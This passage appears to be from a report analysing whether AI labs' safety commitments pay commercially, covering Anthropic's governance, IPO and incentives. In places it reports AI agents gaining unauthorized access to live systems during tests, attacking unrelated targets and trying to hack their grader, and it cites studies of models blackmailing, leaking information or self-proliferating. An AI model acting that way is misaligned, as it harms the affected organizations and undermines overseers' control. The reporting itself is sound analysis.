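The evidence is strongest for recruitment. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Contrary Research notes that Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to lead a new safety team. He had just left OpenAI, where he helped lead a team that was promised 20% of the company's computing power, and he wrote publicly that safety there had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI's failure to keep its computing promise thus helped Anthropic hire one of OpenAI's best-known researchers.

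In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recent hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Safety may be one reason, but Anthropic's shares were also rising fast, which gave people a reason to stay, and OpenAI had more engineers who could leave.

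If researchers accept lower pay to work at a lab they trust, the lab's reputation lowers its costs. In a hypothetical case where 500 researchers each gave up $200,000 a year, the lab would save $100 million a year. Their work could be worth far more than that.

This advantage may shrink as the company grows. Anthropic had about 950 employees in late 2024 and now has more than 5,000. Five people, three of them former employees, told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture.

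### What competitors have copied

The best example of labs copying each other on safety is the safety framework, a document in which a lab says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments were also pressing labs for such policies, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason the other two published theirs.

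Labs have since weakened these documents too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Some labs made theirs depend on what competitors do, so weaker commitments can spread between labs as easily as stronger ones.

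AI companies can behave similarly without copying each other. OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 resembled Anthropic's release of Mythos, but the US government had requested the limited release of GPT-5.6, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*. Influence can also run from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed similar incidents nine days later.

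Anthropic's newest practice is to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. If other labs do the same, it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic or the government prompted them.

### What Anthropic tells investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic says its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises, and warns that a perceived safety lapse could harm it disproportionately. These statements deserve more weight than sales material because a company can be sued for misleading investors. But "may" is a weak claim, and the statement does not show how much revenue safety brings in. Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, which would have helped even without a reputation for safety.

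A safety lapse could hurt a company known for safety more than its competitors. Suppose two labs each have $10 billion in annual revenue, and customers who chose the lab for its safety provide 30% of revenue at one and 5% at the other. If a scandal at each lab drives away half of those customers and 1% of the rest, the lab known for safety loses $1.57 billion a year and the other loses $345 million. This larger potential loss also makes the lab's safety promises more believable.

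A reputation for safety can also make political enemies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." The Pentagon dispute had already shown that such a backlash could be expensive.

Two critics think the prospectus plays down safety. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding like a normal company, and that the company understates both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

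### How the brand held up in 2026

Several events in 2026 strained Anthropic's reputation. The most direct challenge was its July 30 disclosure that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model were taking part in hacking exercises run with Irregular, a testing company. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

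Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, so they occurred in about one run in 47,000. The chance that a model with an internet connection will misuse it could be higher, because most of the runs may not have had one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other labs to conduct similar reviews. The disclosure was embarrassing, which makes it stronger evidence of honesty, but silence would have been risky after OpenAI's announcement. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded with real-time monitoring, stronger isolation of its tests and stricter controls on training. The models had been running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their full abilities. But in August the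 UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate test.

The change to the scaling policy raised doubts about Anthropic's motives. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the binding promise existed when the company was worth $4 billion, was still in place at $183 billion, and was gone at $380 billion. The blog does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and tougher competition could also explain the timing.

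Employees also left in protest. In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon made headlines around the world when he resigned from Anthropic, calling its continued development of advanced AI reckless. When the company's shares began trading on November 19, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human direction.

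A lab that recruits people because they fear AI should expect some of them to object when it moves fast, and journalists will pay attention because the critics worked there. Some of Anthropic's old allies have also turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision and wants AI companies to compete on safety.

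None of these events had a measured effect on sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, which included both the July disclosure and Coxon's resignation. Growth had slowed, but Mowshowitz attributes this to weaker models, the data retention rule and a strong rival. In October, more businesses that use Ramp paid Anthropic than paid OpenAI.

These figures don't rule out some damage. A company with a yearlong contract cannot leave in a month, and an offended customer might buy less next year. Anthropic could look for an effect by comparing renewal rates between customers who cited safety as a reason for choosing it and those who cited coding. Its share price would not show an effect because the shares were not yet trading when these events occurred.

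### What other companies promise

Other companies describe safety differently because they address different people. The table shows each company's main promise and its overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index, which did not cover Microsoft.

| Company | What it promises | Main audience | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Caution at the frontier and reliable models | Businesses, researchers, governments | C+ |
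| OpenAI | AI that benefits everyone, with protections for teenagers | The public, parents, governments | C |
| Google DeepMind | Responsible development, with watermarks on AI-made content | The public, cloud customers | C |
| Microsoft | Security, privacy and human control | Businesses and public agencies | Not rated |
| xAI | A truth-seeking AI with fewer restrictions | Users who find other chatbots too restricted | F |

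Microsoft's promises most closely match what a company's security staff ask about. xAI departs furthest from the usual meaning of safety, with Musk arguing that an AI that wants to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken". According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, by Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its decision the previous month to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim that it slows down. But Robinson's job was to explain OpenAI's safety work to outsiders, so his criticism casts doubt on the main evidence they have about that work.

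### Outside safety ratings

For the institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, user privacy and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for catastrophe.

The grades partly reflect how much a company discloses. The experts relied mainly on public documents and a survey, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that four companies did not answer the survey. These included all three that failed overall (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). The article also notes that the institute has long advocated strong action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral, which ranked last, objected that the method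 penalizes open-weight models, whose users can add their own controls.

There is little sign that buyers use the index. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), from the trade site eWeek, presents the grades as a question about how well vendors govern themselves, but gives no example of a company that chose a vendor because of its grade. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 decision makers in which the leading measures of success with AI were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%).

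Part of the reason is that a car's crash-test rating concerns the buyer's own chance of survival, while much of the AI index covers risks that fall mostly on other people. The grades may have more influence inside the labs. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions, and more than half the companies now answer it. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim would fit Amodei's account that labs change because their staff and recruits care.

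### Fear as marketing

Critics say that warnings about AI double as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful. Tech Trenches traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release, then published it in stages over the rest of the year.

A warning is more believable if outsiders can check it. Anthropic said that Mythos could find serious flaws in software, and it found thousands in major operating systems and browsers. The makers of that software could confirm whether the flaws were real. By contrast, nobody can test Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

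Warnings can also reduce sales. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. Officials cited the models' hacking abilities, which Anthropic had publicized. The government later lifted the restrictions, but a company that only wanted to impress customers would hardly have wanted the suspension.

### The charge of regulatory capture

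In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. A law with a fixed cost of $5 million a year would barely affect a lab with billions in revenue but could ruin a startup. AI Productivity adds that a pause in AI development would favor whoever is already ahead, and Anthropic is close to the front.

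Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. That support is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but it doesn't rule out an advantage over other large competitors.

A year later, safety advocates accused Anthropic of wanting rules that were too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

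Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that the draft bill put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, counters that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill contains. The draft better supports the charge that Anthropic wanted light rules for itself than the charge that it wanted heavy rules for startups.

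### Costly commitments and cheap claims

Customers learn more from a company's promise when keeping it requires a sacrifice and is easy to check. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if many companies in several countries stopped together under terms that outsiders could verify. Neither offered to pause first, so the promise requires no sacrifice from either company until the others agree.

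Anthropic has also made sacrifices on its own. Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic* that the company had a working chatbot in summer 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Anthropic's decision turned out to be very expensive, but nobody knew then how popular chatbots would be, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would knowingly give up. Anthropic did know what it might lose when it refused the Pentagon's terms, in the same month that it weakened its scaling policy.

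At the end of November 2026, Anthropic accepted a six-week delay in releasing advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause to let safety measures keep up with development. At the earlier estimate of $0.7 billion a month, it would cost Anthropic about $1 billion in revenue. Outsiders who see a model released can't tell whether it would have been ready sooner.

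Other commitments are easier to check but require less sacrifice. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists safety goals with deadlines. In February 2026 the company promised to have, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. It reported success in October. Anyone can check the dates, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal. Outside evaluators could make such judgments more believable if they had the same kind of access as employees and were free to publish bad news.

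## How investors and shareholders treat safety commitments

When a lab delays a model or turns down a contract for safety reasons, its owners bear the cost. They may accept it as protection for their investment or press the lab to change course. Investors have put enormous sums into safety-minded labs, but nobody has shown that they paid extra for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both protect safety decisions mainly by giving investors little say over them.

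### How safety could change a company's value

A company is worth what its shareholders can expect to receive from it, with distant or risky payments counting for less. If the payments grow at a steady rate, the company's value is approximately

$$V = \frac{D}{r + h - g}$$

Here *D* is next year's payments to shareholders, *r* is the yearly return investors demand, *h* is the yearly chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless, and *g* is the yearly growth in payments.

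Suppose *D* is $35 billion, *r* is 9%, *h* is 1% and *g* is 8%. The company is then worth $1.75 trillion. A safety program that cuts the chance of disaster to 0.9% raises that value by $92 billion. If the program also slows growth to 7.9%, the gain disappears, and if growth drops to 7.8%, shareholders lose $83 billion.

Safety can also raise *g* if cautious customers stay longer, but it probably has less effect on *r*. In standard finance theory, investors demand a higher return only for risks they cannot spread across many companies, and someone who owns shares in 500 companies can absorb a scandal at one lab. Owning many companies would give less protection against a disaster that also hurt banks and airlines, so investors who own the whole market have some reason to want every lab to be careful.

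Lenders do not share in a company's growth, so they should care more about disasters than shareholders do. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets Anthropic borrow to pay its chip rent. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, a hypothetical rate cut of half a percentage point for a better safety record would save it $210 million in the first year.

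### Investors who sought out safety

Anthropic's focus on safety helped it raise its earliest money. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, led the company's first large funding round, worth $124 million. The next year the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder gave money to AI safety causes, invested about $500 million. These investors worried about AI risk for its own sake and might not have backed a similar company that didn't focus on safety.

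Later investors had more ordinary reasons. Amazon and Google, for example, gained a large customer for their chips and data centers. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no product, at $32 billion. They may have been paying for the talent of its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist, rather than for the commitment to safety implied by its name.

### What Anthropic's share price includes

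Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale. After its first day of trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

Investors bought the whole company, including its coding models, fast-growing revenue and unusual governance, so that price does not show what they think of safety. The company would be worth $1.75 trillion if the business alone justified $1.9 trillion and investors took off $150 billion because they disliked the governance, or if the business justified $1.6 trillion and investors added $150 billion for safety.

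The private buyers also had other motives. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists the buyers as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so they profit when Anthropic grows. The buyers accepted shares without a vote on general matters.

Investors care about who controls a company. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the company published its prospectus, and said the prospectus could move that score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. One open question was whether the founders would have special voting rights.

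Dual-class share structures, which give some shareholders more votes per share than others, have not usually put off buyers of technology shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on companies that have gone public since 1980. Technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may simply mean that founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control.

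The effect of growth on valuation is easier to see. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by about 4% when the company reported slower growth for the third quarter. He thought the drop would have been larger if people had not already known that its models were doing poorly against competitors.

### What protects a safety decision at Anthropic

Anthropic has three main protections against pressure from shareholders. The first is its duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance profit against other considerations, including the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that this status protects directors who put safety ahead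 of profit from investors' lawsuits.

The law permits that choice but does not require it, so a board could instead decide that faster releases strike the right balance. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people harmed by a model cannot sue the board for breaching it.

The second protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. Public shareholders therefore cannot replace most of the board, even if they are unhappy with the share price.

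The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they cannot stop a release themselves. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to leave decisions about releases to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

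The trust also does not fully control who fills its board seats. For one of its four seats, a board committee can reject the trust's choice and let employees vote on it. The trust was temporarily weaker in October, when one of its seats was vacant and its directors held three of the six filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. Until the trust filled the seat, Amodei could outvote its directors with the support of the other two.

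The third protection is a single share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Issuing more stock does not dilute this percentage. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

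This share protects the founders' decisions, whether to delay a model or to hurry it. Each founder also holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the $88.91 closing price on November 20. A 10% fall in the price would cost each of them $2.1 billion. All have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, after which the same fall would cost each about $430 million.

The founders could also turn against the trust. NPR reports that dissolving it would require approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, so they too would lose heavily if the share price fell.

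Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not give in to business pressure and would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. His voting control makes that promise easier to keep if the other founders agree with him, but it does not allow outsiders to enforce the promise.

### Pressure that does not need votes

Contracts may put more pressure on Anthropic than shareholders can, because it must pay what it owes even if a model is delayed. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's financial commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the 12 months after September 30. That averages $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than the company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

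Investors can also attach conditions to funding. Google could tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. A lab that must reach a revenue target to get its next payment has a direct reason not to delay a release.

The offering reduced this pressure. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from it, enough to cover those commitments for roughly 20 months at the same rate. Google's purchase also turned $10 billion of conditional funding into cash, leaving another $10 billion that Anthropic could still request. Selling shares with little control attached gave Anthropic more time to be careful than relying on conditional funding would have. But its commitments total about $900 billion, and it can meet them only by growing or raising more money.

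### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's investors openly pressed it to change its structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the company and the first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. Investors in its $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company within two years. In 2025, SoftBank planned to invest $40 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of the year.

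OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control, then dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The conversion that October removed the limit on investors' returns, as investors had wanted. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new public benefit corporation and received a 26% stake in it. Public officials secured most of the safety terms in the conversion.

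OpenAI's terms are stricter on paper than Anthropic's. In its agreement with California, OpenAI promised that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker adds that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

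| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | A trust with no financial interest | A foundation that owns 26% |
| Directors' duty on safety | Balance it against shareholders' interests | Consider only the mission |
| Explicit power to halt a release | None for the trust | The foundation's safety committee |
| Founders' voting control | 50.1% on most other matters | None |

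However, OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him more distance from the company.

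The foundation's stake gives it a financial interest too. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 10% fall in its value would cost the foundation $26 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing if Anthropic's value fell by the same percentage.

OpenAI's history also shows how quickly a board's formal power can fail. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors pressed hard for his reinstatement. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so investors did not overrule a safety decision. But a board that stopped a major release could face the same opposition from employees and investors.

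### Shareholder votes at large technology companies

Shareholders in listed companies can propose resolutions on AI, though in the United States most are only advisory. Shareholders have usually requested reports on matters such as misinformation or the use of personal data, rather than on catastrophic risk. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2024, about 36% of votes supported a report on how the company obtains data to train its models. At Amazon, a proposal for a board committee on AI won about 10% that year. No AI proposal passed at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft in 2025.

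Founders' voting control makes some of these results look weaker than they were. If insiders cast a share *I* of all votes and oppose a proposal that receives a share *T*, its support among other shareholders is

$$\frac{T}{1 - I}$$

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so he can defeat any shareholder proposal he opposes. In 2024, a proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI received about 17% of the vote, which means that more than 40% of the votes from other shareholders favored it. Alphabet's founders hold just over half of its votes, so they can also defeat any proposal they oppose. At Anthropic, a proposal that every public shareholder supported would receive 49.9% of the vote.

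Companies also gained more power to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, stopped reviewing most company requests to exclude proposals, a change that applied to the season that ran to September 2026. If a company said it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, the regulator's staff generally would not object. Shareholders could still sue, but few small investors can afford to do so over an advisory vote.

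### Share prices after AI failures

The best-known market reaction to an AI error came in February 2023, when an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% on the day the error became widely known, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion. The Nasdaq fell about 1.7% that day, so a simple event study would put the effect of the error at about 6%.

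The error itself probably caused little of that fall in Alphabet's shares. Microsoft had presented a chatbot for its search engine the day before, and investors were worried that Google was falling behind, which the mistake seemed to confirm. Alphabet's shares had recovered by May, although chatbots still made mistakes. If investors mainly feared that Google was too slow, they were encouraging the company to release more AI rather than test it longer.

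A second case is closer to a penalty for poor testing. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% the following Monday, while the broader market fell less than 1%. Here too, investors may have sold because they doubted Google's competence in AI.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can test how investors react when a lab delays a model. The first case was a poor test because researchers usually estimate a share's normal movements from several months of prices, and Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks when the company announced a six-week delay at the end of November.

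The effect might also be too small to detect. If the share price normally moves by about 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, a single announcement has to move it by about 6% to stand out. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is $105 billion, whereas the delay might cost about $1 billion in revenue. For the price to move that much, investors would have to conclude that many more delays were coming, or that careful testing had prevented a very expensive failure.

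Researchers can detect smaller effects by averaging across many events. With 36 separate delay announcements, they could detect an average effect of about 1%. They would need to record whether each delay was a surprise and whether the company released other news that day. They should also separate delays that followed a failed safety test from precautionary ones, since investors learn from a failed test that the model was worse than they thought.

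## Whether the safety that sells also reduces catastrophic risk

Some of the safety that customers pay for also reduces catastrophic risk, especially work that keeps AI agents from exceeding their instructions. But most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of the lab that caused it, and the harm could far exceed what the lab could pay. A lab's financial gain from preventing a catastrophe is therefore much smaller than the benefit to society.

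### Why the market undervalues prevention

A catastrophe could harm a lab's customers along with everyone else, but no customer can buy protection for itself alone. Suppose a catastrophe would do $20 trillion of harm, of which a large bank would bear $2 billion. If a lab cut the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the bank's expected loss would fall by $2 million. The bank would benefit just as much if it bought its model from another company, so it has little reason to pay the careful lab more.

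Catastrophes are also too rare for a lab's record to show much about how careful it is, and reputation deters carelessness only when customers are likely to discover it. A lab with a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe would have a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and a lab with a 0.1% chance a year would have a 99% chance.

One lab's caution also does not stop its competitors from taking risks. Suppose that five labs each have a 0.2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 1%. If one lab eliminated its risk, the total would fall to about 0.8%. But if its customers moved to the other four labs, and faster growth raised each one's risk to 0.25%, the total would return to about 1%.

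The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes similar problems as market failures, in which a company's incentives may not match what is best for society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. A lab that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and governments that compete over AI face a similar choice. Several labs have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence about how well these work in the long run.

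### Harm beyond what a company can pay

Even if courts ordered companies to pay for all the harm they caused, no company could pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit weakens the effect of liability. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Because the utility can lose no more than its assets, it may build the plant even when the risk is not worth taking, and may then spend too little on safety.

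For a lab worth $1.75 trillion, like Anthropic, cutting the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth

$$0.001 \times \$20\ \text{trillion} = \$20\ \text{billion to society}$$

$$0.001 \times \$1.75\ \text{trillion} = \$1.75\ \text{billion to its owners, at most}$$

If the reduction cost $5 billion, society would gain four times what the lab spent, but the owners would lose at least $3.25 billion. Doubling the possible harm to $40 trillion would double the benefit to society without increasing the benefit to the owners.

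The same gap affects how much a lab spends on care in total. Let *x* be that spending, *p*(*x*) the chance of a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do and *W* what the lab is worth, with *x*, *H* and *W* in billions of dollars. Society does best if the lab chooses *x* to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. Owners who care only about money would minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*W*. Suppose *p*(*x*) is 1% divided by (1 + *x*), so the chance is 1% if the lab spends nothing.

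| | Spending on care | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $13.1 billion | 0.07% |
| Best for the owners | $3.2 billion | 0.24% |

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes enough care then owes nothing. If courts in this example required a lab to spend $13.1 billion on care, a lab worth $5 trillion would do so, compared with $6.1 billion under strict liability, even though it could pay for only a quarter of the harm. But a lab worth $1.75 trillion would still find it cheaper to spend less on care and risk being held liable.

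The calculation includes only money. A lab's owners and executives could die in a catastrophe, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. They have less of a reason if they believe a competitor would cause the catastrophe anyway.

### How commercial safety work could help

The safety that sells may also reduce catastrophic risk, because small and large failures can have the same cause. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, and a loss of control could involve the same fault in a much more capable system. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the program that graded them. Training an agent to stay within its task makes it more useful and less dangerous.

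Like jailbreak filters, other safety work can both attract customers and reduce catastrophic risk. Monitoring can catch an agent about to delete a database or one trying to escape. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might help a hospital understand why a model made a wrong diagnosis and help an AI lab detect a model that hides its aims.

Sales can also pay for safety research that no customer would buy. If a lab earned $17 billion every quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, 2% of its revenue would fund about $1.4 billion of this research a year. Amodei adds that safety researchers need capable models to study. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Researchers can learn much more about what goes wrong from today's models. Other labs can adopt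 the resulting techniques once they are published.

The strongest commercial incentive to reduce catastrophic risk may be fear of a smaller disaster. Suppose an agent did $50 billion of damage and governments responded by banning such agents, halving the value of a $1.75 trillion lab. Its owners would lose $875 billion, far more than the direct harm, so they would have ample reason to prevent such an accident. Precautions against it would also make a catastrophe with similar causes less likely. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A lab of Anthropic's size could still pay for that damage, so its owners would have a financial reason to prevent it.

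But a ban would also hurt careful labs, and a lab deciding how careful to be has no financial reason to consider its competitors' losses. The safety that sells also does least to reduce catastrophic risk from failures that customers never see in a milder form. A model that deceived people only when the deception was sure to succeed could satisfy its users for years.

### Safetywashing

Some critics suspect that much "alignment" research just makes models better at office work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an objection to "business alignment", in which labs train models to write code or edit text the way customers like. The paper uses the term *safetywashing* for presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety.

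To see how easily existing tests allow this, Ren and colleagues collected 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined each model's results into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the differences between models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. Correlations range from −100%, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when the two are identical. Tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

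| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing ethical norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Having confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games | −53% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

A lab could therefore improve its scores for ethical knowledge or truthfulness just by building a more capable model, which customers would pay for anyway. But the more capable models tended to flatter users more, though these models are now very old and labs have since worked to reduce flattery. A test whose scores have a low correlation with capability may also still be a poor measure of safety.

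Later studies also found that more capable models aren't reliably safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily models use tools with dangerous functions, in areas such as hacking and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). Models' scores were only weakly related to their rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, so users' preferences would have been a poor guide to this kind of safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were both popular, but Gemini was among the models readiest to use dangerous tools, while Claude was much less ready to use them.

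*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that among models from 2024 and 2025, the more knowledgeable ones completed more customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but tended to do worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). Both figures are uncertain because they are based on only about 20 models.

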